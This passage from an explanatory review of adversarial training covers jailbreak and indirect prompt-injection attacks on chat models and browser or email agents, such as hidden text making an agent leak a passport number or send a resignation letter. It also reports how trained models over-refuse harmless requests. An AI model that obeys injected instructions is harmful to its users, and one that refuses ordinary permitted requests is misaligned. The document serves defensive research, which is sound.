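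The training attacks also need to be updated as the model changes. When the researchers generated them all in advance, against the original model, the worst-case attack success rate about doubled on both Zephyr and Llama-3-8B, rising from 25% to 52.5% on the latter. Many attacks in a fixed set stop working early in training and so no longer expose the model's current weaknesses, even though the set may be just as varied in wording.

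### Training on more varied requests

Hu and colleagues argue that methods like these still cover too little of ordinary language. They distinguish finding the worst change near a given training prompt, which continuous adversarial training does well, from having training prompts that represent the many ways people might ask for something harmful. Citing earlier work, they point out that models remain vulnerable to harmful requests put in the past tense or translated into a language with little training data. Such prompts don't have to be optimised against a particular model.

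Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training, generates the missing prompts with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of only writing from left to right. Given a harmful answer with the prompt left blank, LLaDA fills in requests that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending, and then ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

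They support the method with a bound. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the generator's prompts and natural ones. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The robust risk on natural prompts then satisfies

$$|R_{\text{natural}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

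Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ cannot differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, which is hard to establish for distributions over whole prompts. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts also changes the distribution, which the theorem does not cover. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled or misspelled versions of a request. The last column shows compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

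| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Perturbed activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
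| Distributional training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Training on diffusion prompts and training on perturbed embeddings protect against different attacks. Training on diffusion prompts alone reduced the success rate of diffusion-prompt attacks from 98% to 23%, but Best-of-N attacks still succeeded 88% of the time. Continuous training alone, which perturbs embeddings, protected against Best-of-N but not against diffusion prompts. Only combining the two lowered the worst-case attack success rate to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 18% with distributional training, 75% with MixAT with GCG, and 93% with continuous training.

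Two further experiments show that a greater variety of prompts helps if the additional prompts expose failures. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%, while compliance on XSTest stayed at around 40%. But replacing the 16 most effective prompts with the 16 least effective ones raised attack success to 61% at equal compliance, which is slightly worse than the 54% achieved with one effective prompt.

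The improvement is narrower than the argument about ordinary language suggests. The same method produced the diffusion prompts for both training and testing, although the harmful behaviours in the test came from another benchmark. Distributional training did no better than continuous training against GCG. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, the failures that motivated their method. Their results are good evidence that coverage matters, since protection appeared where they added training data, but do not show how far that protection extends to other natural wordings.

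### Models retrained against automated attackers

AI companies now apply adversarial training to agents, models that read emails, browse the web and use other tools for a user. The main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The companies train other models or programs to find such attacks, then retrain the agent on the ones that work.

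*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event in a conversation that contains the user's passport number, and hidden text tells the model to send the number to the attacker. For training, the researchers generated thousands of successful injections and paired them with responses that ignored the injection and finished the user's task. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar.

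They then ran new attacks, optimised against the retrained model. The table shows the success rates of three automated attackers.

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 resisted the random-looking strings of Beam Search almost completely, even with a tool absent from training. It resisted the natural-language attacks of TAP and Actor Critic much less well. Attacks that adapt to a defended model often succeed where attacks prepared in advance fail, so testing with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look far more robust. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

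These figures are weak evidence of how much of the change came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways and the comparison includes no copy of Gemini 2.5 trained without it. Google DeepMind suggests that the newer model's greater capability made it more vulnerable to natural-language attacks, in which case the training may have helped more than the table shows. But other changes could just as easily have made Gemini 2.5 more robust. The attacks in the test were new, but all three attackers had also supplied training data, so the results don't show how well the model resists new kinds of attacker.

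OpenAI follows a similar procedure with a stronger attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker tests each injection in a simulator and revises it based on the agent's reaction. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version, but the announcement doesn't give the attacks' success rates before and after retraining.

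*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports many more results for a later attacker, also called GPT-Red. This attacker trained by self-play against defending models that were also learning. It earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting the injection and completing their original task. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6.

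To test whether the protection extended beyond the attacks seen in training, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of use out of training, along with the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. GPT-Red then made new attacks on GPT-5.6, with repeated access to the model, in scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on, and fewer than 4% succeeded. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that no human-written attack from a 2025 contest had succeeded.

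The fresh attacks still came from the attacker that had supplied the training data. GPT-Red had trained against models no newer than GPT-5.5, so it had not learned to exploit weaknesses specific to GPT-5.6. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that one class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6, but, as with Google's comparisons, the releases differ in much more than their exposure to attacks.

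A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about cause. Wallace and colleagues trained a small model from the GPT-5 series against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed language model that could test its attacks on the defender, and one that learned by self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the highest final robustness on held-out tests. Since only the attacker differed, this supports the conclusion from MixAT that attacks help more when they adapt as the model changes.

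Product figures from Anthropic are even harder to attribute to training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, after reinforcement learning on simulated web pages containing injections, but it had also introduced new safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that these include probes, first deployed with Opus 4.5, that scan web content and warn the model about likely attacks. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but this result doesn't show why the attacks failed.

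### Do the models merely refuse more?

Increased refusal cannot explain all the results in these studies. The classifiers of Howe and colleagues could not refuse. Their accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved, whereas it would have collapsed if they had resisted attacks by always giving the same label. OpenAI's defending agents also had to complete the user's task to earn their reward. The company says that GPT-5.6 kept its capabilities and passed tests for over-refusal, though its announcement gives no figures for those tests.

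Increased refusal is a serious possibility for chat models. Xhonneux and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024 with 40 harmless questions phrased like harmful ones. In tests reported in *MixAT*, the R2D2 version of Zephyr answered only 30% of these questions, while the version Xhonneux and colleagues had trained on perturbed embeddings answered 97.5%. On XSTest, which is harder, their model answered only 51% of the 250 harmless requests, compared with 99% for the original Zephyr.

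Nearly every method in these studies makes models answer fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, but the size of that drop does not match the size of the gain in robustness. Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered 46.4% of these requests after either continuous or distributional training, down from 66% for the original model. At least one attack worked on 88% of behaviours after continuous training, compared with 36% after distributional training. More refusal cannot explain that difference, though it could explain part of the robustness both methods gained over the original model.

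#### What a lower threshold would predict

Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Training can then reduce jailbreaks by lowering the threshold, so that the model refuses more requests of all kinds, or by improving the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so that their scores overlap less.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

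$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of harmful requests refused}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of harmless requests refused}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Lowering the threshold raises both shares but leaves $d'$ unchanged. One can therefore calculate $d'$ for the original model, look up how many harmless requests the trained model refuses, and work out how often attacks would succeed if only the threshold had moved.

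The original Zephyr refused 1.2% of XSTest requests and resisted 12.5% of PAP attacks, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1. The table shows $d'$ calculated from the figures in *MixAT*, with every failed attack counted as a refusal.

| Training attacks | Harmless requests answered | PAP success: threshold only | PAP success: measured | GCG success: threshold only | GCG success: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
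| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 34% | 6% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 51% | 14% | 40% | 11% | 5% |
| Perturbed activations | 93% | 65% | 62.5% | 61% | 45% |
| PAP paraphrases | 94% | 67% | 2.5% | 63% | 55% |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 74% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 12.5% |

Both methods that trained on paraphrases resist them far better than they would if training had only lowered the threshold for refusing. Training on PAP paraphrases alone is the clearest case, because the model still answered 94% of the harmless requests. R2D2 refused two thirds of the harmless requests but still complied with 65% of the paraphrased harmful ones, so refusing more often did not give it general protection.

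With 40 requests, chance could explain every difference between the threshold prediction and the measured rate for GCG. A lower threshold could therefore explain most of Zephyr's protection against suffixes. The results differ for Llama-3-8B. Based on the figures of Hu and colleagues, a lower threshold alone would reduce GCG's success from 39% to about 22% after continuous training, but the measured rate was 4%. For diffusion prompts, it would reduce success from 98% to about 94%, and the measured rate was 88%. Continuous training thus seems to have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones under GCG, but to have done little more than lower the threshold for diffusion prompts. With distributional training, diffusion prompts succeeded 32% of the time at the same level of compliance.

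These are rough estimates. Real scores may not follow bell curves, some attacks fail without a refusal, and an attacker can try many versions of a prompt instead of sending a single request. XSTest scores also depend heavily on how the test is run. The original Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the harmless requests in *MixAT* and 66% in the work of Hu and colleagues, so compliance rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

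#### A better test

Comparing models over a range of strictness would be more informative than comparing them at one setting. *MixAT* makes a version of this comparison by applying factors from 0 to 1.5 to the weights that training added, which moves the model gradually from its original behaviour to an exaggerated form of its trained behaviour. As the factor rose, attack success fell faster with MixAT than with continuous training, while usefulness was similar or better throughout. At factors above 1, both models lost usefulness by refusing too much. Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty that protects ordinary behaviour and the number of attack steps in training. At every level of compliance, distributional training resisted diffusion prompts better than continuous training or MixAT with GCG.

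These comparisons show that some training methods produce models that are better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They do not include the original model with a lower threshold for refusing, which is needed to test whether adversarial training merely makes a model refuse more. Researchers could lower that threshold by strengthening the original model's refusal signal until it refused as many harmless requests as the adversarially trained model. If both models then resisted the same share of attacks, training would only have lowered the threshold, but if the trained model resisted more, it would have learned to distinguish the requests better.

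The harmless requests in such a test should go through the same attacks as the harmful ones. XSTest contains no adversarial suffixes or persuasive rewrites, so a model that refused anything with a strange suffix would score well on it and also resist GCG, without being any better at recognising harm. Adding suffixes to harmless requests would expose this, because the model would refuse those too.
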